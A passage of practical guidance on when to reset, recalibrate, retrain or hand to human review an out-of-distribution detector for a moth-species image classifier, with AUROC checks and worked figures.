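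### When to recalibrate, retrain, refer or leave alone

The cheapest steps come first, because they may make the others unnecessary.

1. **Reset the threshold.** Use recent verified ID inputs and keep the initial score. If recent ID inputs score clearly higher than those from before deployment, the ID data has changed. Update the ID features and the held-out set, and retrain the classifier if it also names known species less accurately.

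2. **Audit both sides of τ.** If few OOD inputs get through, or catching them would cost more in false alarms than it is worth, leave the detector alone.

3. **Test whether the features can separate the labelled inputs in the band.** For each one, subtract its highest similarity to the other labelled ID inputs from its highest similarity to the other labelled OOD inputs, and compute the AUROC of the result. With 12 OOD and 48 ID inputs, chance alone gives 50% with a standard error of about nine points, so a value below 70% is unconvincing. If a larger sample also gives a value near 50%, a memory built on these features is unlikely to help. Try another encoder, or retrain this one with the verified OOD examples. Synthetic outliers are an option when there are too few real ones.

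4. **Recalibrate if the features separate the inputs and OOD inputs are common enough to fill a memory.** Run the new score in the background first, with its own reset threshold and the safeguards against contamination. Let it make decisions only after an audit of the disagreements shows a net gain.

5. **Use verified labels if the features separate the inputs but OOD inputs are rare.** A memory in the style of CHILD can start with a handful of confirmed cases, whereas pseudo-labels from such a stream would mostly be wrong.

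6. **Refer the band to a person if mistakes there are expensive and no score resolves them.** In the example with 10,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, the band makes up 5.7% of the stream. Reviewing all of it would lower the share of OOD inputs accepted from 36% to 24% without rejecting any more known moths.

A detector that passes step 4 can fail it later, when the season or the camera changes. The operator should keep computing the initial score, regularly repeat the audit of disagreements, and switch back to it if the recalibrated score no longer performs better.
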